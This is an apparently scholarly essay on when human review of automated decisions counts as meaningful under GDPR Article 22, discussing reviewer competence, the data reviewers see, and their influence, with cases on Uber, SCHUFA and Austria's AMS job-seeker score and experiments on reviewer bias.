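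A certificate of attendance is weak evidence of what an assessor has learned. The Dutch authority suggests giving assessors some cases to decide before they see the algorithm's result, then comparing their decisions with it. A controller can also add misleading data or results to the work to see whether assessors notice. If a bank clerk misses nine out of ten planted errors, that suggests a lack of competence, though the clerk may have been rushed.

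Even people who know their subject well can be unable to use a system's output. In 2021 Portugal's data protection authority, the CNPD, examined exam-monitoring software and found that staff lacked guidance on how to read its scores. Lecturers generally know a good deal about cheating and are used to making decisions about exam papers. But without an explanation, a score of 70 might mean a 70% chance that the student cheated, that the student moved more than 70% of the class did, or 70 points on an arbitrary scale chosen by the software company. One lecturer might start an investigation at 60 and another at 90, while a third might investigate everyone the software marked in red. A page of instructions could have explained to staff what the scores meant, although it would not have made them accurate.

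### One person or a team

Few people are experts in both a medical specialty and machine learning. The Dutch authority accepts that evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the decision, and that one assessor may not be able to specialise in both. It suggests a "team-in-the-loop" in such cases, in which the people who decide about data subjects work with colleagues who know how to evaluate the algorithm. The AEPD also envisages supervision by more than one person in some cases.

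The Guidelines expect "someone" to have both the authority and the competence, and the French, German and Spanish versions also refer to a single person. On a literal reading, a doctor who knows about tumours and an engineer who knows about the diagnostic software do not meet the criterion together, because neither meets it alone.

That reading is too strict if the doctor makes the decision. A judge who hears an expert witness on DNA evidence is still competent to decide the case, and a doctor who calls the engineer about a strange result is in much the same position. The doctor needs to know enough to recognise that the result is strange and to understand the engineer's answer. The purpose of the test probably doesn't require the doctor to manage without the engineer's help.

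If the two decide jointly, the wording fits less easily, but the arrangement can still work if they discuss the case and can change the result together. It is much harder to defend a process in which the engineer checks the software, the doctor checks the patient's details, and each passes the file on. Each may assume that the other has dealt with anything odd about the result. For example, if only the doctor knows that the patient has an unusual condition, and only the engineer knows that the software performs badly on people who have it, nobody connects the two facts when reviewing the result.

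The Dutch authority also uses "team-in-the-loop" for this kind of process, in which different people check the input, parts of the analysis and the final result. Another advantage it sees in teams is that they spread the mental load, so that no assessor is solely responsible for a decision about someone. This helps the assessors, whose work is stressful, but when everyone has some responsibility, there is a risk to the data subject that nobody will feel able to stop the decision. A controller can reduce that risk by naming one member to make the final decision and ensuring that the specialists have time to answer questions about individual cases. An engineer who has only given the doctors a talk is not part of the team in any useful sense.

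### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In a dispute between drivers and the ride-hailing company Uber, the Amsterdam courts considered what reviewers do and know. When Uber's software detected signs of fraud, Uber could permanently deactivate the driver's account. *Uber judgment*, a note on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber told the drivers its decisions were final, with no possibility of reactivation. The drivers argued that the decisions were based solely on automated processing, without meaningful human intervention.

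In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three linked cases against Uber and its competitor Ola. It found that Ola had subjected drivers to automated decision-making under Article 22. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found this for workers. But in the case about Uber's deactivations, the court accepted that people had been sufficiently involved.

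That ruling is easy to confuse with a separate one from 14 April 2021, in which the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers within a week. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court concluded that the dismissals could be regarded as solely automated. But this was a default judgment, meaning that Uber had not appeared to defend itself. The court therefore had no evidence from Uber about its reviewers, and the ruling gives little help with what a reviewer needs to know.

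The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the appeals in the three linked cases on 4 April 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion from the District Court on deactivation. Uber maintained that one or more people from its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually after receiving a signal of possible fraud. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge these employees had. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a warning and a temporary block, and whose cases the team had then decided on the basis of a conversation.

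The court found only that Uber had not proved the Kraków staff were competent; it did not find them incompetent. A general statement that people had looked at each case was no longer enough. On this reasoning, a controller that relies on human review should be prepared to show who its reviewers are, what they know, and some cases in which their work changed the outcome. Training records would help with the first two, but files on drivers whom the team had cleared after a fraud signal would probably have been more persuasive.

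The court's interest in conversations is more surprising, because the Guidelines do not require a reviewer to hear the data subject before a decision. But a conversation can provide evidence the reviewer lacks. An investigator in Kraków can see that a driver took a long detour, but not that the police had closed the road. The investigator might learn this from a phone call, but not from more training. A reviewer does not need to speak to every data subject, since a clerk who can see a complete loan file may have no questions to ask. The case for a conversation is stronger for the drivers, because deactivation ended their work on the app and people can often answer an accusation of fraud.

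Uber did later describe its reviewers' training. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal court's order to give two of the drivers information about the decisions, and it had to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by a drivers' union that supported the case. In a statement quoted in *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023), the company described the staff who had reviewed the accounts as "specially trained to spot the types of behaviour" that could affect riders' safety. If so, they had subject knowledge. The statement did not touch on whether they knew how often the fraud signals were wrong, which is what a reviewer needs to know before relying on one. (The Dutch data protection authority's 2026 fine on Uber came from a separate proceeding.)

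The information that the drivers won is close to what a competent reviewer would need, since an employee who acts on a fraud signal should presumably know at least as much about it as the driver is entitled to know. The appeal court ordered Uber to explain which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight they had, so that the drivers could understand the decisions and challenge them. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) notes that the court did not let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions.

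### Models that nobody fully understands

Some respondents to the Dutch consultation argued that meaningful human intervention is impossible where an algorithm relies on data and methods that nobody can explain in terms people understand, as with machine learning systems that look for complex patterns. If they are right, nobody could be competent to review such a system's decisions, so adding reviewers or training them better would never take those decisions outside Article 22.

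The Dutch authority did not go that far in its consultation version. It thought meaningful intervention was generally easy to organise for rule-based algorithms, which follow a decision tree or a formula, but that the complexity of machine learning could be a problem. However, it added that techniques under development may provide enough insight. Other respondents also pointed to "explainable AI", a group of methods for explaining a model's results.

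The objection also assumes a higher standard than the Guidelines set. They require competence "to change the decision", which a person can have without being able to trace every calculation in the model. The reviewer needs enough knowledge to disagree with a result for a good reason. Two of the Dutch authority's examples involve errors that a person can correct without knowing how the model combines its variables. In one, an algorithm treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud, and a human quickly sees that someone has misplaced a comma. In the other, an algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

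Those errors are easy to catch, however. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of a combination of 400 variables, but there is nothing strange in her file and the clerk would have lent her the money. If the model has a better record than the clerk in such cases, it is hard to say what a competent clerk should do. Overruling the model may replace a good prediction with a worse one. Deferring to it may be rational, even for a clerk with no automation bias, but if the clerk defers every time, the review adds nothing. An explanation that the model gave most weight to a recent change of job would help, because the clerk could find out why the applicant changed jobs and whether her new one is secure. Such explanations simplify the model, though, and can mislead a clerk who takes them too literally.

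The respondents are therefore probably right about some systems. If nobody at the bank can say anything useful about why the model rejects people or when it tends to be wrong, and its clerks have no independent basis for judging the applicants, the bank should treat the decisions as solely automated and look for an exception in Article 22(2).

The bank would still have to explain the model. A controller that takes solely automated decisions must give data subjects meaningful information about the logic involved, and the Article 29 Working Party says that "complexity is no excuse" for failing to do so. In its example, a lender that relies on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale to the applicant, though not the full algorithm. A bank that can explain a score to its applicants can also explain it to its clerks. If it can't explain the score to either, it should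 probably choose a simpler one.

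## The data a reviewer must consider

A clerk with full authority and good training can still confirm a wrong rejection if they never see the fact that would have changed it. The Guidelines therefore add that a reviewer "should consider all the relevant data". But the Article 29 Working Party did not define "relevant" or list the data it had in mind.

### What counts as relevant

In a loan application, the phrase could cover five kinds of information:

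| Kind of information | Example | Use to the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The system's inputs | Monthly income, missed payments | Spotting an error or an odd figure |
| The output | A score, or the word "reject" | Comparing it with the clerk's own view |
| The reasons for the output | A recent change of job lowered the score | Checking whether the reason makes sense for this applicant |
| Facts the system never had | The missed payments date from the month her employer went bankrupt | Judging whether the usual pattern applies |
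| What the data subject says | She has signed a new contract | Correcting or completing the file |

A bank clerk could have complied with the draft's phrase "available input and output data" by reading all 400 variables the system used, without reading the applicant's covering letter. Under the final wording, the clerk can skip most of the variables but has to read the letter, and may have to look for facts outside the file, which is harder for the bank to plan for.

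The Working Party distinguishes data that people provide, such as questionnaire answers, from data that a company observes, such as location data from an app, and data that someone has derived, such as an existing credit score. Derived data needs particular care because it may itself be a prediction. If the clerk's screen lists "payment reliability: low" between the applicant's age and salary, the clerk may mistake another company's model output for a record of the applicant's behaviour.

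"Relevant" is probably best read as covering any fact that could properly change the decision. A fact can predict repayment and still have no proper place in a lending decision. Ethnic origin might correlate with default in a bank's records, but a clerk who refused loans because of it would be discriminating unlawfully. In a less obvious example from the Guidelines, a credit card company lowers a customer's limit after analysing other customers who live in the same area and shop at the same stores. The company's statisticians would call that analysis relevant, but the customer may never have missed a payment. A reviewer should at least look at her own record before accepting a conclusion based on other customers.

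The consultation version of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens guide has the controller first decide which factors are relevant, with help from its assessors. An algorithm can assess some factors, such as whether a job applicant has the minimum years of experience, while others, such as the quality of the writing in a cover letter, generally need a human reader. The authority does not treat the controller's list as complete and wants assessors to be free to add factors. It warns that a decision may still be solely automated if assessors have no freedom to judge whether the algorithm uses the right data. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final guide also covers relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

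This goes further than the Guidelines, but it closes a gap. If a bank alone could decide which data were relevant, it could list only the system's inputs, show them to the clerk, and comply with a standard it had set itself.

A reviewer who considers all the relevant data may still fail the test. Privacy International's *Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2017) objected that considering all the data was "insufficient to demonstrate meaningful human involvement". It gave the example of COMPAS, American software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge formally makes the decision, but the software's score can determine the outcome, especially if the judge relies only on the score or has not been warned that the software can be inaccurate or unfair.

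### Rereading the same file

In the Guidelines' example of a decision that falls outside Article 22, the reviewer "takes account of other factors". The Working Party did not say what "other" excludes. If it excludes only the system's recommendation, a clerk can rely on the income and payment history in the file. If it excludes everything the system used, a clerk who carefully reads the whole file and agrees with the rejection has considered no other factors, and the decision is solely automated.

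The more lenient reading is better. A reviewer has to consider all the relevant data, which normally include the inputs, so it would be strange if considering the inputs did not count towards the review. The strict reading would also make a complete file impossible to review, because a clerk who already had every relevant fact would have to find an irrelevant one.

A person can also notice something the system missed without needing new information. In the Dutch authority's fraud example, the assessor spots a misplaced comma in the same number the algorithm used. In its delivery company example, an algorithm and an employee both receive a customer's complaint about a delivery person. The algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. The employee reads the text of the complaint, which the algorithm doesn't use, to see whether it is specific and serious, since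 a vague complaint may be an attempt to harass the delivery person.

A credit scoring system might count three missed payments and lower a customer's score. A bank clerk reviewing the decision might see in the same file that each missed payment was for €4, on an old phone contract, and give them much less weight.

Rereading does not always help, however. In another of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and the assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. The clocking-in time was correct, and an assessor who could see only the time records could not have found the reason for it. The blank field for a protected address falls between these cases, because the assessor sees the same blank as the algorithm but has to know, or find out, why it is blank.

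The strict reading is therefore right that reviewers need to be able to go beyond the algorithm's inputs. Those who never can will miss every case like the warehouse employee's. The authority asks organisations whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. It seems reasonable to require that reviewers can add facts and that they do so when a file gives them a reason, but not that they add something to every file.

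When a clerk rereads a file and agrees with the system, the result is the same as if the clerk had only clicked "confirm". A short note can show that the clerk read the file. For example, "Income matches payslip, four missed payments since March, no explanation given" takes under a minute to type, and a clerk who had not opened the file could not have written it.

### What the data subject adds

"All the relevant data" is broad enough to include what the data subject told the controller before the decision, whether or not anyone asked for it. However, the Guidelines expressly mention the data subject's additions only for a review after the decision.

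Many application forms end with a box for anything else the applicant wants to mention. A scoring system may well ignore it because free text is hard to score, so the clerk may be the only one who could take it into account. If the bank leaves the box off the clerk's screen to save space, nobody will read an applicant's explanation of her missed payments.

Article 16 of the GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The Working Party applies this right to the profile or score as well as to the inputs. In its example, a computer system at a doctor's surgery places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile can be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill, but the patient may still add a statement, perhaps based on a more detailed examination elsewhere. Additional information can therefore be relevant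 without proving the system wrong. Similarly, a bank's score may accurately describe people who have had three employers in two years, but an applicant may still want the clerk to know that all three belonged to the same group of companies and that each move was a promotion.

A reviewer must consider relevant information but does not have to accept it. Suppose the system rejects an applicant because her income is €1,900 a month, and she tells the clerk by telephone that she started a new job last week at €2,700. A clerk who types "customer called" and confirms the rejection has not considered her new income. The clerk should find out whether the higher income would change the decision and, if so, ask for her employment contract. If she can't produce it, the clerk can reasonably keep the rejection.

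If she sends the contract, the clerk will probably enter the new figure and run the score again. This is sensible but does not finish the review. If the system still returns "reject" and the clerk passes that on without further thought, the bank has made a second automated decision with better data.

The call may also reveal facts that hurt the applicant, such as her new job lasting only three months, and the clerk cannot ignore those either. The clerk will also hear her accent, which has nothing to do with whether she can repay. The Dutch authority similarly warns that letting people consider more variables is not always better, since they may view a case through their own biases.

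People can add useful information only if they know what data the controller used. If an applicant doesn't know that the bank recorded her income as €1,900, she may send evidence of her good character instead of correcting the figure. The right to an explanation of automated decisions is partly meant to give people this knowledge. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch authority wants explanations to let people check the accuracy of the data, give their view and challenge the decision. Privacy International wanted people to be able to ask what would have to change for them to get a different result, and the answer would tell them which documents to send.

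### How much to show, and in what order

The Guidelines don't cover how a controller should present data to a reviewer, although a reviewer can easily miss a fact that is buried in a crowded screen. The Dutch authority fills much of this gap in its consultation version. It warns that too little information makes it hard to reach the right decision and that too much can overwhelm the assessor. It doesn't specify an ideal amount, and leaves organisations to think carefully about what to show.

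At one extreme, the bank's clerk sees only a name and a score of 0.5. The authority uses the same figure as an example of abstract data. Without context, an assessor cannot tell what the score is based on or how it compares with others. The bank could partly fix this by adding a line such as "12 in 100 earlier borrowers with this score defaulted, against an average of 4 in 100". The clerk would then understand the score but still know nothing else about the applicant, and so would have no basis for disagreeing with any particular rejection. The bank should therefore treat the rejections as solely automated, however well it explains the score.

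At the other extreme, the clerk sees all 400 variables. Reading them at five seconds each would take more than half an hour, and the clerk would remember few of them. If the screen showed only the dozen that affected the score most, the clerk would see the case much as the system weighed it. That list would leave out anything the system wrongly ignored, and perhaps a blank field that needs explaining. A better screen would also show unusual values, missing values and the applicant's own statements, with the rest one click away. The Dutch authority suggests that the interface could let assessors check, correct, request and add data, which matters most when a value is exceptional.

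Badly presented data can lead even highly trained people to make mistakes. The authority's example is the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. In the authority's account, the screen did not clearly show the aircraft's direction or show its speed at all, so the crew had to compare figures by hand and do calculations in their heads or on scrap paper. A bank clerk has more time, but may also make mistakes when working out an applicant's monthly debts from four screens.

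The order of the data matters too. People tend to judge later information against the first piece they receive, an effect known as anchoring. The authority worries about files that open with a label such as "potential fraudster". It cites research by Green and Chen (2021) showing that assessors are more likely to see a risk when the result includes a risk score. Colour can have a similar effect, because a red score may suggest that someone has committed fraud when the system has only found a resemblance to earlier cases. Alphabetical order can also be unfair. If assessors run out of time while working through a list sorted by place, people in Amsterdam will face more investigations than people in Zoetermeer.

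A bank can reduce anchoring by showing the clerk the file first and the score only after the clerk has noted a provisional view. This takes longer, and it does not work when the system has chosen which files the clerk sees. If an investigator's list contains only people flagged for fraud, the investigator knows that each of them was flagged, even if the screen hides the label. The authority suggests mixing in some people whom the algorithm did not select, so that assessors cannot simply trust its selection. Those people then come under scrutiny without having given any reason for it. The authority also suggests replacing a general risk score with a more specific one, such as "risk of theft" or "risk of vandalism", which gives the assessor a claim to check.

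Treating a decision as solely automated just because the reviewer saw the score first would be too strict. Courts usually hear the prosecution before the defence and still acquit some defendants. But a clerk will find it much harder to disagree with a label at the top of the page if they have two minutes and the explanation for the missed payments is on another screen.

### Data the reviewer may not collect

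Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. This principle, called data minimisation, conflicts less than it seems to with a duty to consider everything relevant, because the controller can usually argue that a fact is necessary if it would change the decision. The requirement that data be "adequate" also supports that duty, since a bank that judges people on too little data may breach the principle.

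A reviewer often can't know whether a fact is relevant before collecting it. A year of bank statements might show why an applicant missed payments, or might show only unrelated spending. If the bank demanded statements from all 1,000 rejected applicants because they would help 20 of them, it would collect a lot of unnecessary data about the other 980. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership raised a similar problem about the draft's bicycle-hire example. To find out whether a refusal seriously affected a particular customer, a company might have to collect more data about them, contrary to data minimisation. The Centre proposed judging the effect on an average person unless the company already had better information.

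That solution does not work for the reviewer, who has to notice when someone is not average. It is better to ask only when something in the file needs explaining, and then only for the missing fact. The clerk can ask why she missed payments in March before asking for any documents, and a letter from her former employer may then be enough.

The Dutch authority notes that people may experience a request for more information as negative and that further investigation can affect them significantly. If the clerk calls the applicant's employer to check her salary, the employer learns that she is trying to borrow money. The authority suggests that training should cover these effects, alternatives to contacting the person, and when further investigation is useful.

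The limits are tighter for the special categories of data in Article 9, which include data about health, religion and ethnic origin. An organisation may process them only if one of the article's exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. In the warehouse example, the calendar entry about a dentist's appointment probably counts as health data. The employee's consent may not be enough, because people cannot easily refuse their employer. Employment law may provide another exception, but the assessor doesn't need to know about the dentist. An entry reading "authorised absence until 11:00" would explain the late arrival just as well. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a blank address field needs to know that the address is protected, but not what it is.

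Sensitive facts are harder to handle when they are the explanation. If the loan applicant tells the clerk that she missed her payments during cancer treatment, the clerk can't disregard this without ignoring something plainly relevant, but may breach Article 9 by typing it into the file. The clerk can ask for her explicit consent to record it, or write that the missed payments had a temporary cause that has ended. Even this note may reveal too much if the rest of the file makes the cause obvious.

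If she refuses consent and no other exception applies, the clerk has to decide without the fact. The Guidelines do not cover this situation. "All the relevant data" should presumably mean all the relevant data that the reviewer may lawfully consider. Otherwise, a decision could count as solely automated because the reviewer complied with another part of the GDPR. The bank could not make the same argument about data it already holds and has given to its system. If it claims minimisation prevents it from showing the clerk a variable, it should have to explain why the system needed that variable. It may have a good answer, for example that the variable slightly improves the model's accuracy overall but made no difference to this applicant.

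### Evidence of what the reviewer saw

Two of the cases already described partly concerned the information available to reviewers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's staff had spoken to drivers, which is relevant to their data as well as their competence. The Portuguese authority criticised exam-monitoring scores provided without guidance, which is also a problem of how data is presented. In both cases, the reviewers' information was only one of several problems, so neither decision shows how much data must be missing for a review to fail the test.

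A controller that wants to rely on human review will need to show what information its reviewers had. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, has acknowledged its regulator's concern that human intervention after an automated selection was not always meaningful, or that the administration could not yet show that it was. A bank can keep a copy of each version of the clerk's screen, a log of the documents the clerk opened, and the clerk's note. The log is the weakest evidence of the three because it shows only that the clerk opened the payslip, not that the clerk read it.

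## Whether the reviewer influences the result

Under the Guidelines, someone who routinely applies a system's output "without any actual influence on the result" does not count as a human reviewer, even if they could have influenced it. A clerk who reads the whole file, knows what the score measures and has full power to overrule it meets all three criteria, but is still excluded if they simply confirm every rejection the system produces.

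The Working Party didn't define influence. A strict regulator might say that a reviewer has influence only if some results change. A lenient one might find it enough that a result would have changed if the reviewer had disagreed. An intermediate view is that a reviewer has influence if they would have disagreed whenever the file contained a good reason to.

The strict view is unfair to a bank with a good system. If the system gets 500 files in a row right, a careful clerk will change none of them, and neither will a clerk who approves them without reading them. The lenient view adds nothing to the authority criterion, which already requires the bank to act on the clerk's disagreement. The middle view fits the purpose best because it distinguishes the careful clerk from the careless one, but it depends on what the clerk would have done with files that may never have come up.

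Some lawyers prefer a standard closer to the strict view. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) adopts the legal scholar Sarra's standard, which requires a human to intervene specifically and materially in the individual decision, in a way that would have altered the outcome. General monitoring is not enough. Taken literally, this standard would make every confirmed rejection solely automated, because a clerk who confirms a result doesn't alter it. Even if the same clerk read two applicants' files with equal care, the decisions could be classified differently just because the system had made a mistake in one of them.

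When a reviewer routinely agrees with the automated decision, checking the three criteria often reveals why. Mike notes that the Portuguese authority thought the lecturers who lacked guidance on exam-monitoring scores might end up routinely validating them. But even if a reviewer meets all three criteria, an inspector still has to ask whether the reviewer influences the result.

### The SCHUFA judgment

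The Court of Justice instead asked how much the score determines the outcome. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, which calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the results to lenders. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco recount in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for her data. It told her the score but described the method only in general terms, citing trade secrets. After a German data protection authority rejected her complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice in October 2021.

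Only the bank could refuse the applicant, so the Wiesbaden court asked whether SCHUFA's score can be a decision under Article 22 before anyone has acted on it. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that it can, if the third party receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The Court reached this answer by going through three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

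- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court thought it broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Court treated this condition as met.
- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

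The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could call its score mere preparation and would not have to explain the logic behind it to the applicant. The bank might have to explain it but would generally not have the information. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on SCHUFA, which knows how the score works.

Mike reads the judgment as requiring that a human reviewer genuinely evaluate the automated result. That rule is sensible, but it is hard to find in the judgment. The Court's remarks on human intervention concern the safeguards that people must have once a solely automated decision exists. The Court did not examine what the bank's employees knew, what they saw on their screens or how long they spent on a file. It did establish that having a person decide after the score is produced does not take the score outside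 Article 22 if that person's decisions nearly always follow it.

This can produce two different answers about one loan. Suppose a clerk reads 1,000 rejections carefully and changes 20 for good reasons. Under the Guidelines, the clerk is meaningfully involved, so the bank's refusals are not solely automated. Yet a low score still led to a refusal in 98% of cases, which seems close to "almost all". The bureau's score could then be an automated decision even though the bank's refusal is not. The Court set no percentage and did not distinguish lenders that follow the score after checking it from those that follow it unchecked.

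### The Austrian job-seeker score

The Austrian courts took five years to apply both ideas to the same system. Austria's public employment service began developing a scoring system, AMAS, in 2016 to help its advisers judge jobseekers' prospects. AMAS used data such as age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties and previous career to calculate the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It then placed the person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. It did not take motivation, addiction, debts or housing into account.

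The group mattered because the service wanted to focus its help on people with medium prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still use 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not the expensive specialist training.

The service, known as the AMS, always insisted that advisers would decide, and its training slides of April 2020 presented the score as a "second opinion" (AMS, 2020). But according to the same slides, advisers did not decide when a fixed rule determined the group, as it did for young people and people with a promised job, or when the result of a further check of the person's prospects differed from the adviser's conclusion.

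On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system from 1 January 2021, the day its use was to become compulsory, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority's main objection was that no law specifically authorised this kind of profiling. It also found a breach of Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers, but considered that they did not bind the service and were not open to outside checks. It could not rule out that some decisions would rest on the profile alone.

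On 18 December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban, the first reversal in the case. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and saw the score as one source of information for advisers. It held that the guidelines bound the service and required advisers to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide. The authority had also argued that shorter consultations might lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court replied that whether the service prevented misuse of the system was a separate question from whether the processing was lawful.

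That separation is the weak point of the 2020 judgment. The Guidelines' condition is about what people routinely do. If advisers adopt every score because they have no time for anything else, that routine would make the decisions solely automated, so it is not a misuse of a lawful process.

The authority appealed to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It held that the score could itself be an automated decision if it was decisive for the group a jobseeker was placed in. This was possible even though advisers made the final decision, because in SCHUFA, too, someone other than the producer of the score had done so. The advisers' training and instructions might show that the grouping did not rest exclusively on the score, but they did not rule out that the score was decisive.

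The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because it could not tell whether the score was decisive. The lower court had made no findings on which other factors advisers considered or how much these counted. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did add that the employment service's governing statute contained nothing that would satisfy the exception for decisions authorised by law. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco therefore overstate the judgment when they say the court ruled that the system made automated decisions.

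The ruling also extended SCHUFA to an organisation that produced its own score. The German case involved a bureau, a bank and an applicant, and the Court of Justice was concerned that the bank could not explain a score it had bought. The Austrian service had no such gap, because it made the score and employed the advisers who used it. But if SCHUFA did not apply for that reason, an organisation could avoid the judgment by moving its scoring in-house, and the person with the low score would be no better off. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof was unwilling to let a possibly formal split between the calculation and the decision settle the matter. It has kept to this approach since, and in a June 2026 case about credit information it again asked whether an automated result played a decisive role (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

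On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again annulled the ban, this time making the findings that had been missing. PPC Land reports that the court distinguished the case from SCHUFA because the advisers' role was substantive. They always interviewed the jobseeker first. They could see a detailed explanation of the grouping and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible. They were trained to look for factors the system did not consider, such as housing and debts, and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score. Once an adviser had corrected a value, the system could not overwrite it. The service also monitored corrections so it could intervene if advisers were routinely accepting the scores.

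The last of these findings is the most relevant to influence because it concerns what advisers do with their power. But the court was judging a system that had never gone into compulsory use. It saw "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions, and PPC Land doesn't report how often advisers in the pilot had corrected a score. The Polish counsellors also had a working correction function but rarely used it.

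The court allowed no ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the employment service had already deleted the system's data in autumn 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out reviving the system despite the court victory. Nobody will therefore find out how much influence Austrian advisers would have had.

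### What reviewers do in experiments

The Austrian authority had also relied on expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. Experiments do not consistently support this. Besides automation bias, researchers have found its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice even when following it would serve them better.

The largest recent test that resembles a bank's or employer's review comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added numbers against the clock,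 to simulate work, and decided how much of a sum to return to a lender, to simulate repaying a loan. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The experiment had three arms:

| Arm | Professionals | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Applicants' characteristics only |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality |
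| "Generic" AI | 477 | Advice from a model that used both, and favoured men and Germans |

The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. They also showed each professional how much weight the model gave to every characteristic, so the reviewers were fairly well informed.

The warning made no visible difference. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italian applicants.

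Yet the professionals often went against the AI's advice, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The AI's bias still affected the reviewers' choices as a group.

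These professionals had a great deal of influence on the results, but it did not protect the applicants whom the generic model disfavoured. A finding of "actual influence" is therefore limited evidence that human review protects applicants. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

One limit of the study is that adding up numbers is a poor proxy for a real job. The researchers also acknowledged that the AI's advantage over the professionals may be overstated, because they did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. Finally, they deliberately gave the professionals only the characteristics that the generic model used, which removed the advantage a bank clerk has in being able to read a covering letter or telephone the applicant.

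In a University of Washington experiment, participants' choices of job candidates came to reflect the bias in AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, and names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias.

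The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. When four candidates are equally good, nothing in their files counts against a biased recommendation, so a participant who follows it is not ignoring evidence. Such ties are common near a bank's cut-off score, and they are probably the cases where a system has the most influence and a reviewer has the least reason to notice it. The Washington participants could have seen the bias only by comparing several choices, which a clerk who handles one file at a time rarely does.

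Thirteen of the Joint Research Centre's professionals also took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Reviewers who get no such feedback may not find out which of their overrides were mistakes.

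### Green's objection and the replies

If reviewers are this unreliable, a rule that depends on them may do harm. Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. Second, relying on that oversight legitimises faulty or controversial systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and can blame that official when something goes wrong.

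Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the system. This would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution, but Green did not conclude that agencies should remove the reviewer.

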